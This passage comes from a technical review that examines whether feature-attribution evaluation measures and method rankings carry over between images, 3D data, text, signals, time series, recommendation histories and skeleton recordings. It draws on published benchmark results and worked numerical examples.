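| Images and volumes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Images and point clouds | −0.06 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Volumes and point clouds | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Images and volumes are both regular grids, which may be why their rankings are more alike. The high correlations for complexity are weak evidence that explanation quality transfers between data types. Klein and colleagues point out that the complexity measures treat each pixel or point separately, ignoring its position, so they favour methods that highlight a few scattered pixels over those that highlight one compact region.

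The volume results probably contain an error. Each of the 17 methods has the same rank on three of the 11 faithfulness measures, and these ranks largely follow the order in which the table lists the methods. That could happen if the scores were missing or tied and the software sorted them by position. Leaving out these three measures hardly changes the correlation between images and volumes, which becomes 0.61.

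Differences in subject matter or model quality may also explain part of the change in rankings. No dataset or network appears under two data types, and all three volume datasets are medical. Some of the volume models are much less accurate, classifying about 80% of cases correctly on the adrenal-gland data, compared with more than 99% for the image models on retinal scans.

### LIME's first place on point clouds

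In LATEC, LIME and KernelSHAP have more features to score on point clouds than on images or volumes. Each point is its own feature, so a point cloud has 1,024. LATEC groups an image's pixels into 16 × 16 patches before running these methods, which leaves about 200 features, and it divides volumes into 7 × 7 × 7 blocks, which leaves 64. These counts seem to conflict with Klein and colleagues' suggestion that the two methods do better on point clouds because the data have fewer dimensions.

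LIME's success in LATEC is even stranger because the paper's appendix lists only 10 samples for each LIME or KernelSHAP explanation. Ten samples cannot determine 64 separate coefficients, let alone 1,024. The penalty LIME adds makes the problem solvable but cannot supply the missing information, so many of the scores must be largely noise.

LIME's last place on images may reflect these settings more than the method. Its first place on point clouds is a reason to doubt the measures, especially since they hardly agree with each other there. Including random attributions in the comparison would test this. If random attributions also ranked near the top, the problem would be that the measures don't transfer to point clouds, and LIME's change in rank would not be evidence about LIME.

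### Expected Gradients

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice and state that it consistently ranks among the top methods for faithfulness and stability. Their table supports this for images, where the method is second on mean faithfulness rank and first on stability, and for volumes, where it is fourth on mean faithfulness rank and second on stability.

Expected Gradients is an average method on point clouds. Its mean faithfulness rank is 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle value of 7.5, and its mean stability rank is exactly 7.5. In the appendix's results for the two convolutional networks, it ranks last of 11 methods on faithfulness and second from last on stability. The faithfulness measures disagree with each other, so these results don't prove that Expected Gradients is poor on point clouds, but they do contradict the claim of consistency.

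### OpenXAI's stability ranking on other data

LATEC includes RIS, so its results partly test whether OpenXAI's stability ranking transfers. Five methods appear in both benchmarks, and the table ranks them against each other, with 1 as the most stable.

| Method | Tables, OpenXAI | Images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
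| Gradient times input | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| KernelSHAP | 4 or 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| LIME | 4 or 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The image ranking almost matches the table ranking, apart from the swap at the top. On all three of LATEC's data types, the gradient is more stable than Integrated Gradients. One possible cause is OpenXAI's unusual setting for Integrated Gradients, which leaves out the distance from the reference input. In LATEC, Integrated Gradients behaves very much like gradient times input, as expected from the original formula.

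The benchmarks differ in noise, number of samples and models as well as data type, so comparing their rankings doesn't isolate the effect of data type. LATEC used 10 altered inputs for each RIS score, while OpenXAI kept 100. The random error in LIME and KernelSHAP also depends on their settings, so their ranks may be weak evidence about the effect of data type.

LATEC doesn't include PGI, so it cannot test OpenXAI's main faithfulness ranking with the same measure. On tables, PGI ranks the gradient and LIME above gradient times input. LATEC's faithfulness measures, which mostly replace features instead of adding small noise, rank gradient times input above the gradient on all three data types. Given the earlier examples, this reversal would be expected from the difference in measures alone, even if data type had no effect.

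### Steadiness within a data type

Klein and colleagues report that rankings typically generalise well between datasets and architectures within a data type. The exceptions are the CAM methods and LRP, whose ranks differ more between architectures. On images, for example, Grad-CAM++ ranks fourth of 14 methods on faithfulness for the convolutional networks but 14th of 17 for the transformer.

In their separate tables for convolutional networks and transformers, the faithfulness rankings of the methods that work on both architectures have a correlation of 0.72 on images, 0.88 on volumes and 0.60 on point clouds. All three are far higher than the correlation of −0.06 between images and point clouds.

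Rankings are less consistent between datasets. The correlation is 0.46 between ImageNet and the retinal scans, 0.64 between ImageNet and the satellite images, and 0.60 between the two specialised datasets. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from average ranks that the paper rounds to whole numbers. Their average, 0.57, is slightly below the correlation of 0.60 between images and volumes, but each dataset's ranking is noisier because it averages only three networks.

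Other image studies found less agreement. Duan and colleagues found few strong correlations between the rankings in Meta-Rank, and Nishankar and colleagues found weak agreement between architectures on most individual measures. The main reason for the difference is probably that LATEC's rankings average over 11 faithfulness measures and several datasets, which removes much of the variation a single measure would show.

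A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a method's score on one measure and one network is its general quality, with a variance of 1 across methods, plus an unrelated error with a variance of 4. For a single measure, the correlation between two networks would be

1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20

If 11 measures had independent errors, the correlation between their averages would be

1 / (1 + 4/11) = 0.73

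Real measures share some of their errors, so averaging helps less than this. Still, the average ranking can be steady even when the rankings on each measure are unreliable. Someone who evaluates methods with one measure on one network should expect the lower figure. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that most of the measures share, such as a preference for methods that calculate contributions.

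### M4: images and text

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, compared faithfulness on images and text. They used 5,000 photographs from ImageNet with nine image models, and film reviews with five language models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Their benchmark has five measures:

- MoRF removes the most important features first and records the average fall in the prediction.
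- ABPC is the gap between the curves for removing the least important and the most important features first.
- PScore compares an attribution with the average of the same method's attributions for several models.
- Infidelity tests how well an attribution predicts the effect of random changes.
- SynScore tests whether an attribution finds an artificial patch that the team painted on the images and trained the models to depend on.

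Li and colleagues included random attributions for ResNet-50 to test each measure. On ABPC, these score below 0.01, while Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad score between 0.37 and 0.42. MoRF separates them less clearly, with random attributions at 0.599 and Grad-CAM at 0.628, because removing many pixels in any order damages a prediction. SynScore is 0.078 for random attributions and at least 0.998 for all three methods, so it detects useless attributions but cannot rank the good ones.

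A more basic weakness of PScore is that it measures whether a method gives similar results for different models, not whether those results are faithful. A method that always highlighted the centre of the image, whatever the model, would match its own average exactly and get a perfect score of 1.

The team standardised each measure within each model, reversed the sign of infidelity and added up the results to get one number per method. Five methods have results for both vision transformers and language models. They include Generic Attribution and two versions of Bidirectional Explanations (BT/H and BT/T), all designed for transformers. The table gives each method's average score, calculated from the published results for four vision transformers and five language models. Higher scores are better.

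| Method | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional Explanations, BT/H | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Bidirectional Explanations, BT/T | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| SmoothGrad | −1.0 | −4.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.7 | 1.1 |
| Generic Attribution | −3.3 | 0.1 |

The ranking of the five methods changes considerably between images and text. SmoothGrad falls from third to last, and Integrated Gradients rises from fourth to first. The rank correlation is only 0.10, but five methods are too few for a reliable estimate, and two of them are versions of the same method.

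SmoothGrad's failure on text is more convincing than the correlation because the method ranks last on all five language models. Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is the noise, which SmoothGrad adds to the embeddings when it is applied to text. A suitable amount of noise is hard to find there. If they are right, better settings might restore its ranking, and the result would be about how to adapt SmoothGrad to text.

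LIME has the highest average on text, at 1.3, but Li and colleagues left it out of the image comparison because it first has to divide each image into regions. They acknowledge that LIME resembles the measures MoRF and ABPC, which could inflate its score. LIME creates samples by removing words, much as these measures do.

M4 also doesn't fully hold the measures constant. Its breakdown by measure for language models covers only MoRF, ABPC and PScore, and omits PScore for one model whose vocabulary differs from the others', so the image and text averages may combine different measures. The best method also varies within a single data type. Among image models, Grad-CAM ranks first on ResNet-50, but Integrated Gradients does on the larger ResNet-101 and ResNet-152.

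### Replacement values on images, sound and brain signals

A comparison between data types also depends on what the evaluator replaces removed features with. Hsieh and colleagues tested three replacements on images, sound recordings and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain. One sets features to zero, and another, based on ROAD, fills them in from their neighbours. Their own replacement, AIM, uses values from an adversarial copy of the input, altered slightly to make the model fail.

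The evaluators compared how fast accuracy fell when they replaced the most important features first with how fast it fell when they replaced the least important first. The table gives the method that ranked as most faithful. "Absolute" means that the evaluators ignored the signs of the scores.

| Data | AIM | Filled in from neighbours | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
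| Sound, waveform | Absolute gradient | Absolute Integrated Gradients | Absolute Integrated Gradients |
| Sound, frequencies over time | Absolute SmoothGrad | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG, by electrode | Squared SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG, by time | Squared SmoothGrad | Absolute gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG, by frequency | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

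The winning method changes with the data under every replacement. It also depends on the replacement, since in every row the winner under AIM differs from the winners under the other two. If one study used zeros on images and another used AIM on sound, a difference between their rankings could come entirely from the replacements.

Hsieh and colleagues favour AIM partly because random attributions generally scored closer to zero with it, as they should. That is good evidence that AIM introduces less bias of one kind, but the way it builds the adversarial copy probably favours gradients. It repeatedly moves every feature in the direction that increases the model's error. In a linear model, all features would end up the same distance ε from their original values, so replacing feature i would change the output by

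ε · |wᵢ|

The best order would then rank the coefficients by absolute value, as the absolute gradient does. The results for sound and EEG fit this, since all five winners under AIM are versions of the gradient or SmoothGrad. When zeros are the replacement, Integrated Gradients or its absolute version wins in three of the same five rows. On tables, OpenXAI differs from other benchmarks in whether it favors sensitivity or contribution. This difference therefore seems to reappear on signals, and it depends on the replacement as well as the data.

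## Time series: what carries over and what breaks

The order of the readings in a time series carries much of the information, whereas the order of the columns in a table is arbitrary. This makes it harder to say what a single feature contributes, or to remove a feature without adding something new to the data.

### What is special about time series

Neighbouring readings in a time series carry much of the same information, as neighbouring pixels do in an image. An electrocardiogram (ECG) may record the heart's electrical activity 500 times a second, so each reading is nearly the same as the next. Perturbing one reading at a time may therefore make every reading look unimportant.

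The evidence may also be a shape or a frequency. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, built artificial series whose label depends on whether the frequencies of two waves add up to at least 60. Each wave lasts 100 readings and completes between 2 and 10 cycles. An attribution method still has to divide the credit among individual readings, though none of them has a frequency on its own. *TimeSliver* (2026) also argues that the evidence is often spread over many time steps. Its test keeps only the top-ranked readings, sets the others to zero and retrains the model.

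Zero and the mean can be informative too. In shop sales data, zero means nothing sold that day. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, also fills missing records with zero, so the model receives the same value for no sales and no data. Many benchmark series are rescaled to have a mean of zero, so setting a segment to zero inserts a flat stretch at the average, which the model may associate with one class.

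### A replacement that creates evidence

A small fault detector shows what can go wrong. Let J be the largest jump between neighbouring readings, and let the logit for "fault" be

z = 3J − 4

The series 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 has a jump of 2 between the fifth and sixth readings, so z = 2 and the probability of a fault is 0.88. A correct attribution ranks those two readings first.

| Change to the series | J | Probability of a fault |
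|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.88 |
| Readings 5 and 6 set to zero | 4 | 0.9997 |
| Readings 1 and 2 set to zero | 2 | 0.88 |
| Readings 5 and 6 replaced by a straight line between their neighbours | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Setting the readings that the correct attribution highlights to zero creates a bigger step, which raises the model's predicted probability of a fault. Deletion rewards a fall in that probability, so it ranks an attribution that wrongly highlights the first two readings higher. With the straight line, the correct attribution ranks higher by a wide margin. PGI would also rank it higher, because small noise elsewhere in the series creates jumps far too small to change J.

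The opposite happens with a normal series in which every reading is 2. The probability of "normal" is 0.98, but setting any two neighbouring readings to zero creates a jump of 2 and lowers it to 0.12, so every attribution looks excellent, even a random one. Replacing readings with zero therefore gives misleading scores for both classes, but in different ways.

### Synthetic series with known important points

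Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, avoided unnatural replacements by generating their own data, so they could replace each removed value with a new draw from the known background distribution. Their 70 datasets combine ten designs with seven kinds of background signal. Each series has 50 features over 50 time steps. They made a box of values in each series informative by adding 1 for the positive class and subtracting 1 for the negative class.

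"Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions" compared ten explanation methods and a random control on two LSTMs, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. No method was consistently best, and the architecture affected the results more than the method did. On the standard LSTM, removing the values ranked most important lowered accuracy hardly any faster than removing random ones.

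The measures also conflict in the published scores for the temporal convolutional network. "Match" is the area under the precision-recall curve for the known important values (higher is better), and "accuracy" is the area under the accuracy curve as those values are removed (lower is better).

| Method | Match, fixed box | Accuracy, fixed box | Match, moving box | Accuracy, moving box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
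| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.90 | 0.225 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.00 | 0.241 | 92.90 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 62.20 | 0.335 | 84.00 |

With the fixed box, the two measures rank the first three methods in opposite orders. Ismail and colleagues warn that a steep fall in accuracy does not show that a method has found the right features. In most cases, the methods with the steepest fall had the lowest precision and recall.

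The methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every feature within them. The rescaling in the last row addresses this. It scores each time step by how much the attribution changes when that step is removed, scores each feature the same way, and multiplies the two scores. This requires much more computation.

Ismail and colleagues also gave the same numbers to an ordinary convolutional network as if they were an image. Its attribution maps picked out the informative values, while those for the temporal network blurred them across each time step. The failure therefore comes partly from how the network processes time. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) reused the benchmark and again found large differences between architectures. Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP did best on the temporal convolutional network,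 and transformers were the hardest to explain.

A model does not necessarily use the points known to be important. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, object that a good model may need only a fraction of them, so a faithful attribution can have low recall. Turbé and colleagues add that a constant shift lets a network rely on a simple average without learning anything about time.

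### InterpretTime

Turbé and colleagues designed their benchmark, InterpretTime, to meet both objections. It perturbs the series and observes how the model responds, so it needs no assumption about which points are important. They replace readings with random draws from a normal distribution. They also train the models on series altered in the same way, with up to 80% of the readings replaced in blocks of one to seven, so that the perturbed series resemble the training data.

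The main score records the relative fall in the predicted probability,

(f(x) − f(x′)) / f(x)

as readings disappear in order of importance, and takes the area under the curve. Higher is better. The benchmark covers artificial series, engine recordings called FordA, and ECGs in which the network looks for a conduction fault. The table gives averages over these three datasets, calculated from the published scores.

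| Method | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Random | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Shapley value sampling ranks first or joint first in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and network. KernelSHAP ranks last in all nine and scores below random in four, although both methods estimate Shapley values. The likely cause is sampling error, since each artificial series has six features and 500 time steps, and KernelSHAP has to estimate all 3,000 scores at once.

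The mean rank correlation between the nine combinations is high, at 0.76, but most of that comes from the top- and bottom-ranked methods. For the four methods in between, the correlation is only 0.39. The second-ranked method is Integrated Gradients on the recurrent network and DeepLIFT SHAP on the convolutional one, with a near tie on the transformer.

Šimić and colleagues point out that training on damaged series doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing model. Averages can also hide a few predictions that fall sharply while the rest barely change, so *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) examines the whole distribution of falls across the series.

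### Scores that differ by class

The fault detector example suggests that a replacement can work for one class and fail for another. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) showed in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* that this happens with real data. They tested five attribution methods on four public datasets and two convolutional architectures, ResNet and InceptionTime. Their replacements included zero, random noise, the local mean and a range of constants.

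Like ABPC in the M4 benchmark, their degradation score is the average gap between two perturbation curves:

DS = average of (probability, least important first − probability, most important first)

A good attribution has a positive score, and a random order scores about zero. The score is negative if perturbing the readings ranked most important does less damage than perturbing those ranked least important.

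On Wafer, a dataset of sensor readings from semiconductor production, occlusion scored 0.329 on ResNet when the evaluators used local means and −0.164 when they used Gaussian noise. The network and attributions were the same, but the ranking nearly reversed. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients ranked first and second with local means, and last and second from last with noise. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.70.

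To expose differences between classes, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty. For two classes with average scores DS₀ and DS₁,

adjusted score = mean DS − α · ½ |DS₁ − DS₀|

With α set to 1, the adjusted score equals the score of the worse class if both classes count equally in the mean. The sample contains 300 series per class, so the approximate score of the better class can be calculated from the published figures. The table gives four results for occlusion.

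| Dataset and network | Replacement | Mean score | Worse class (adjusted score) | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, InceptionTime | Zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | Zero | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Local mean | 0.329 | 0.038 | 0.620 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Gaussian noise | −0.164 | −0.367 | 0.039 |

When zeros replace the original values on FordA, occlusion has one of the best mean scores in the study, but for one class it is no better than a random order. Reporting only the mean would hide this. The mean would also change with the mix of classes in the test set, even if every attribution stayed the same.

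Baer and colleagues suggest that networks learn to associate certain values with a class, so replacing important readings with such a value can reinforce the network's prediction. Their results with constant replacement values fit this explanation. On FordA and FordB, a value of 0.5 often gave the best adjusted score, while negative constants usually gave negative scores. No constant was neutral for every dataset and network.

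The penalty is useful as a warning, but it does not correct the measurement. If a method explains one class better than another, the penalty is just as large as if the replacement had caused the difference. With seven classes, as in the fourth dataset, the formula averages the differences between all pairs, which can hide one badly explained class. Separate scores for each class are more informative.

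### Perturbation scores and known locations

The same team then asked whether the class differences came from the attributions or from the replacements. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (June 2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues generated series of 150 readings with a known pattern (a level shift, pulse, wave or trend) in a random position. Compared with class 0, the pattern in class 1 was twice as strong in four of the eight datasets and twice as long in the other four.

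They scored the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion in two ways. One was the degradation score, with zeros and with Gaussian noise. The other measured how well the highest attributions matched the pattern's location, from 0 for a random order to 1 for a perfect match.

Attributions matched the pattern better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets. For long and short pulses on InceptionTime, for example, the gradient's match was 0.73 for class 1 and 0.27 for class 0. But the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six of the eight datasets. The rank correlation between the two measures for individual series ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and classes.

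The conflict may extend to the ranking of methods. Averaged over all the datasets and both classes, the gradient has the highest published match score on ResNet (0.23, against 0.18 for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 for occlusion) and ties with Integrated Gradients for the highest on InceptionTime (0.37, against 0.28 for occlusion). In the February study, occlusion was often the best method by degradation score and the gradient was usually the worst. The datasets differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

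A good perturbation score is therefore weak evidence that an attribution has found the pattern that separates the classes. The score may still be right about which parts of the input the model uses. A network might recognise class 0 by the absence of a strong wave, so a faithful attribution would not need to highlight the weak wave. Baer and colleagues note that a model may also use only the edges of a level shift, while their measure requires the attribution to cover all of it.

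The data may even contain a shortcut. The study standardised the series before training, and if it standardised each one separately, the level of background noise would differ between the classes. A wave of amplitude 1 over 40% of the readings raises the variance from 1 to 1.2, and a wave of amplitude 2 raises it to 1.8. After standardisation, the background noise would have a standard deviation of 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. A network could use that difference to classify the series without using the wave, and the replacement noise, with a standard deviation of 1, would no longer match the background in either class.

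*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a software package for generating time series with planted patterns. Baer warns that if anything else distinguishes the classes, high accuracy does not suggest that a model uses the planted pattern.

### Segments and sets of replacements

One way to handle overlapping readings is to perturb them in segments. Changing 20 scattered readings can create up to 40 artificial jumps, while changing one segment of 20 creates at most two. Segments also make Shapley values practical to compute. An exact calculation takes 2⁵⁰⁰ evaluations for 500 separate readings, but 1,024 for ten segments. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) cites work in which such grouping greatly reduced computing time while preserving accuracy. However, a short spike shares its score with the rest of its segment.

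Segment length seems to matter less than the values that replace the readings. Šimić and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods under 23 replacements, on five architectures and five datasets. No method or replacement was best in every case. In early tests, an unsuitable replacement could move the predicted probability from 1 to 0 after a minimal change, whether or not the changed readings were relevant.

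They therefore use several replacements and give more weight to those that suit the dataset and model. Their combined score is higher when a method separates important from unimportant readings by a wide margin and does so consistently across the series. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* also combines replacements, using constants and Gaussian noise based on either one time step or the whole series. It measures how much these replacements harm the performance of several separately trained classifiers. The results depend less on one model's quirks, but they reflect what classifiers in general can use rather than what the explained model uses.

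### Recommendations from a history of events

A history of films watched or videos played is also a sequence, but of events rather than readings. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, September 2026) compared ten methods on such histories. The data were short-video histories of 100 or 1,000 events (KuaiRand) and film ratings (MovieLens).

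The benchmark trains one copy of each network on complete histories, which is used to compute the attributions, and a second copy on histories with 5% of the events missing, to prepare it for inputs with gaps. The evaluators sort the events by attribution, divide them into about 20 groups, remove one group at a time and record the second network's prediction. The score is the Pearson correlation between each group's average attribution and the predicted probability after that group is removed.

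A faithful method scores near −1, because removing the most important events should leave the lowest probability. Suppose three groups of events have average attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If removing each group in turn leaves probabilities of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.75, the correlation between attribution and probability is −1. Probabilities of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50 would instead give +1, meaning the method ranked the groups in reverse order of importance.

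| Method | Network | KuaiRand, 100 events | KuaiRand, 1,000 events | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Convolutional | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |
| GradientSHAP | Convolutional | −0.986 | −0.940 | −0.792 |
| KernelSHAP | Convolutional | −0.978 | −0.823 | −0.867 |
| LIME | Convolutional | −0.582 | −0.224 | −0.897 |
| Grad-CAM | Convolutional | 0.067 | 0.458 | 0.021 |
| Attention tracing | Plain transformer | 0.930 | 0.178 | −0.951 |
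| Attention tracing | SASRec | 0.375 | 0.142 | −0.032 |
| Attention tracing | BERT4Rec | −0.746 | −0.529 | −0.944 |
| Random | None | −0.071 | 0.064 | −0.012 |

Integrated Gradients is consistently faithful by this measure, but attention tracing, which combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers, is not. On the shorter KuaiRand histories, attention tracing scores +0.930 on a plain transformer, where the events with the most attention mattered least to the prediction, and −0.746 on BERT4Rec, a transformer designed for recommendation. Weighting the attention by gradients, as Grad-SAM does, gives scores between −0.825 and −0.948 on the same three transformers.

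Pandey and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients only on the convolutional network and the attention methods only on transformers, so the benchmark does not show that Integrated Gradients transfers between architectures. The BERT4Rec result also needs checking because, according to the paper's appendix, the team trained this network only on MovieLens.

Scores near −1 are easier to reach than they seem because each remaining probability is an average over the whole test set, which removes most of the variation between individual histories. A method could order the groups correctly on average and still be wrong about many users. The second network may also rely on different events from the first, in which case the test counts a difference between the networks as an error in the attribution.

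### Metric transfer

Measures that remove or replace readings partly carry over to time series, since they still usually separate attributions from a random order. In InterpretTime's classification tasks, every method except KernelSHAP beat a random order in all nine combinations. Kechyn found a similar separation for sales forecasts by applying deletion and insertion to 30 grocery series and comparing the curves with those for a random order. The average gap in favour of the attributions was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, both statistically significant.

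The gaps varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 on deletion and 0.44 on insertion. If they followed a normal distribution, the attributions would do worse than a random order in about 18% of series on deletion and 27% on insertion. The test can therefore support a claim about the method's average performance, but not about how well it explains a particular forecast.

The class effects show that a measure can separate explanations from random order on the whole dataset but fail to do so for one class. An evaluation on time series should report each class separately, with a random control for each. These studies leave OpenXAI's own measures largely untested, because they use other tests of faithfulness and do not report PGI, PGU or the three stability ratios.

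### Ranking transfer

The order of the methods transfers less well, even between time-series datasets. Pandey and colleagues ran seven methods on the convolutional network. The rank correlation is 0.78 between the two KuaiRand versions but −0.09 between the shorter version and MovieLens. GradientSHAP falls from first to sixth. The top methods score similarly on KuaiRand, so part of the reordering may be due to chance.

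Five methods appear in both InterpretTime and LATEC, the benchmark of images and 3D data. Lower average ranks are better.

| Method | Images, LATEC (of 17) | Time series, InterpretTime (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| GradientSHAP | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 6.0 |

Integrated Gradients moves up most on time series, while KernelSHAP is last in both rankings, probably because it had too few samples. But Pandey and colleagues found KernelSHAP highly faithful on histories of 100 events, where it had only 100 scores to estimate. KernelSHAP's rank seems to depend more on the number of features than on the data type.

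Whether rankings on time series match those on tables depends on the benchmarks compared. Shapley value sampling ranks first in both InterpretTime, which tests time series, and BEExAI's tests of neural networks on tables. Both benchmarks replace features outright. OpenXAI, which adds small noise to tables, ranks the gradient near the top, but the gradient often scores below zero in Baer and colleagues' February study, which replaces time series readings.

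An ECG study supports the idea that the choice of replacement values matters more than the data type. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained 90 convolutional networks and replaced the readings each explanation method ranked highest with values interpolated from their neighbours, plus a little noise. Neighbouring ECG readings are similar, so this is closer to OpenXAI's small noise than to deletion. SmoothGrad, which measures sensitivity, came first. Replacing the 30% of readings it ranked highest reduced the networks' score for separating the classes to about 0.50, the level of guessing, compared with about 0.75 for most other methods and 0.92 for Grad-CAM.

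SmoothGrad ranked first, but its maps still resembled the originals to some extent after Arends and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. Part of each map must therefore reflect the shape of the ECG rather than what the network had learned.

The pattern of disagreement between methods transfers better than their ranking. In the ECG study, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed moderately with Integrated Gradients and related methods, but the two groups did not agree with each other. Krishna and colleagues had found the same two groups on the COMPAS tabular data.

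A new method's lead can also depend on the architecture. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tested its own method on five networks for hospital records, measuring how far the prediction fell when important events changed. The method led on four networks, with scores of up to 0.097. On the fifth it scored 0.016, against 0.067 for Integrated Gradients and 0.071 for the rescaling that Ismail and colleagues introduced. The rescaling beat Integrated Gradients on all five networks, although some margins were within sampling error.

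## Skeleton data: a direct test of OpenXAI's measures

Skeleton data record a movement as the positions of a person's joints in each video frame. These time series have an extra constraint, because bones keep neighbouring joints a nearly fixed distance apart. A research group in Trondheim has applied OpenXAI's measures to such data, with random attributions as a control. In the group's first study, PGI often failed to distinguish two explanation methods from the control, but it succeeded in the second study, which was on infants.

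### Joints, streams and scores

The first study, *From Movements to Metrics*, appeared as a preprint in February 2024 and in a journal that March. It uses NTU RGB+D 60, a dataset of more than 56,000 recordings of 40 people performing 60 everyday actions in front of a depth camera. Each skeleton has 25 joints, each with three coordinates.

The model, EfficientGCN-B4, is a graph convolutional network. In each layer, a joint combines its own values with those of the joints connected to it. The network receives every movement as three streams:

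- Position is where each joint is.
- Velocity is how far each joint moves from one frame to the next.
- Bone is the line from each joint to its neighbour on the skeleton.

The study tests CAM and Grad-CAM, which score every joint in every frame. It averages the scores over the frames to rank the 25 joints. As in OpenXAI, PGI changes the top K joints, PGU changes the rest, and both measures are areas under the curve. Here K runs from 1 to 25, with 50 perturbations of each recording.

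The study also had to adapt the three stability ratios, which divide the change in the attribution by the change in the input, output or internal values. It computes a separate RIS for each stream. For RRS, it uses the logits at the end of the network as the internal values, while OpenXAI takes them from the first layer.

### Moving one joint at a time

*From Movements to Metrics* moves each joint a fixed distance r in a random direction and keeps that displacement for the whole recording, because adding independent noise to every number, as OpenXAI does for tables, would make the joints jitter from frame to frame. The standard value of r is 2.5 cm, within the camera's usual tracking error of 1 to 7 cm.

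The preprint calls these perturbations "biomechanically correct", but they do not preserve bone lengths, because each joint moves in its own direction. Suppose the wrist moves 2.5 cm to the right while the elbow stays in place. A 25 cm forearm then measures 27.5 cm when it points right and 22.5 cm when it points left, so its length changes as the arm swings.

If both ends of a bone move 2.5 cm in uniformly random directions, its length typically changes by about 2 cm, or 8% of the forearm's length. The study also uses displacements of up to 80 cm, and at 80 cm the forearm would typically be more than a metre long. The journal version drops the phrase "biomechanically correct" and describes the small displacements as realistic tracking errors, which is more accurate because a real camera also gets bone lengths wrong.

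A fixed displacement also leaves velocity unchanged, because velocity is the difference between two positions and both shift by the same amount. PGI therefore tests the position and bone streams but hardly tests the velocity stream, even if the network relies on it heavily.

### PGI and PGU for two actions

The preprint reports results for the actions that the network recognises best and worst. The network classified 275 of 276 recordings of "jump up" correctly, but only 174 of 272 recordings of "writing". CAM and Grad-CAM have identical PGI and PGU scores throughout, so they share one row in the table.

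| Action and attribution | Measure | 2.5 cm | 10 cm | 40 cm | 80 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, CAM and Grad-CAM | PGI | 2.08 | 4.11 | 10.86 | 15.06 |
| Writing, random | PGI | 2.19 | 4.61 | 12.23 | 14.99 |
| Writing, CAM and Grad-CAM | PGU | 1.51 | 3.81 | 7.83 | 10.79 |
| Writing, random | PGU | 1.83 | 4.91 | 9.16 | 13.25 |
| Jump up, CAM and Grad-CAM | PGI | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.051 | 2.281 |
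| Jump up, random | PGI | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.080 | 5.474 |
| Jump up, CAM and Grad-CAM | PGU | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.938 |
| Jump up, random | PGU | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.060 | 1.149 |

For "writing", random attributions score higher on PGI at every displacement except 80 cm, although the confidence intervals overlap. For "jump up", the scores are nearly equal up to 5 cm, and random attributions score higher beyond that. PGU gives the expected result for "writing", but for "jump up" it does so only at 40 cm and above.

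The tiny scores for "jump up" are an extreme case of the problem with confident models. The area covers 24 steps of K, so a PGI of 0.002 means the probability changed by less than 0.0001 on average.

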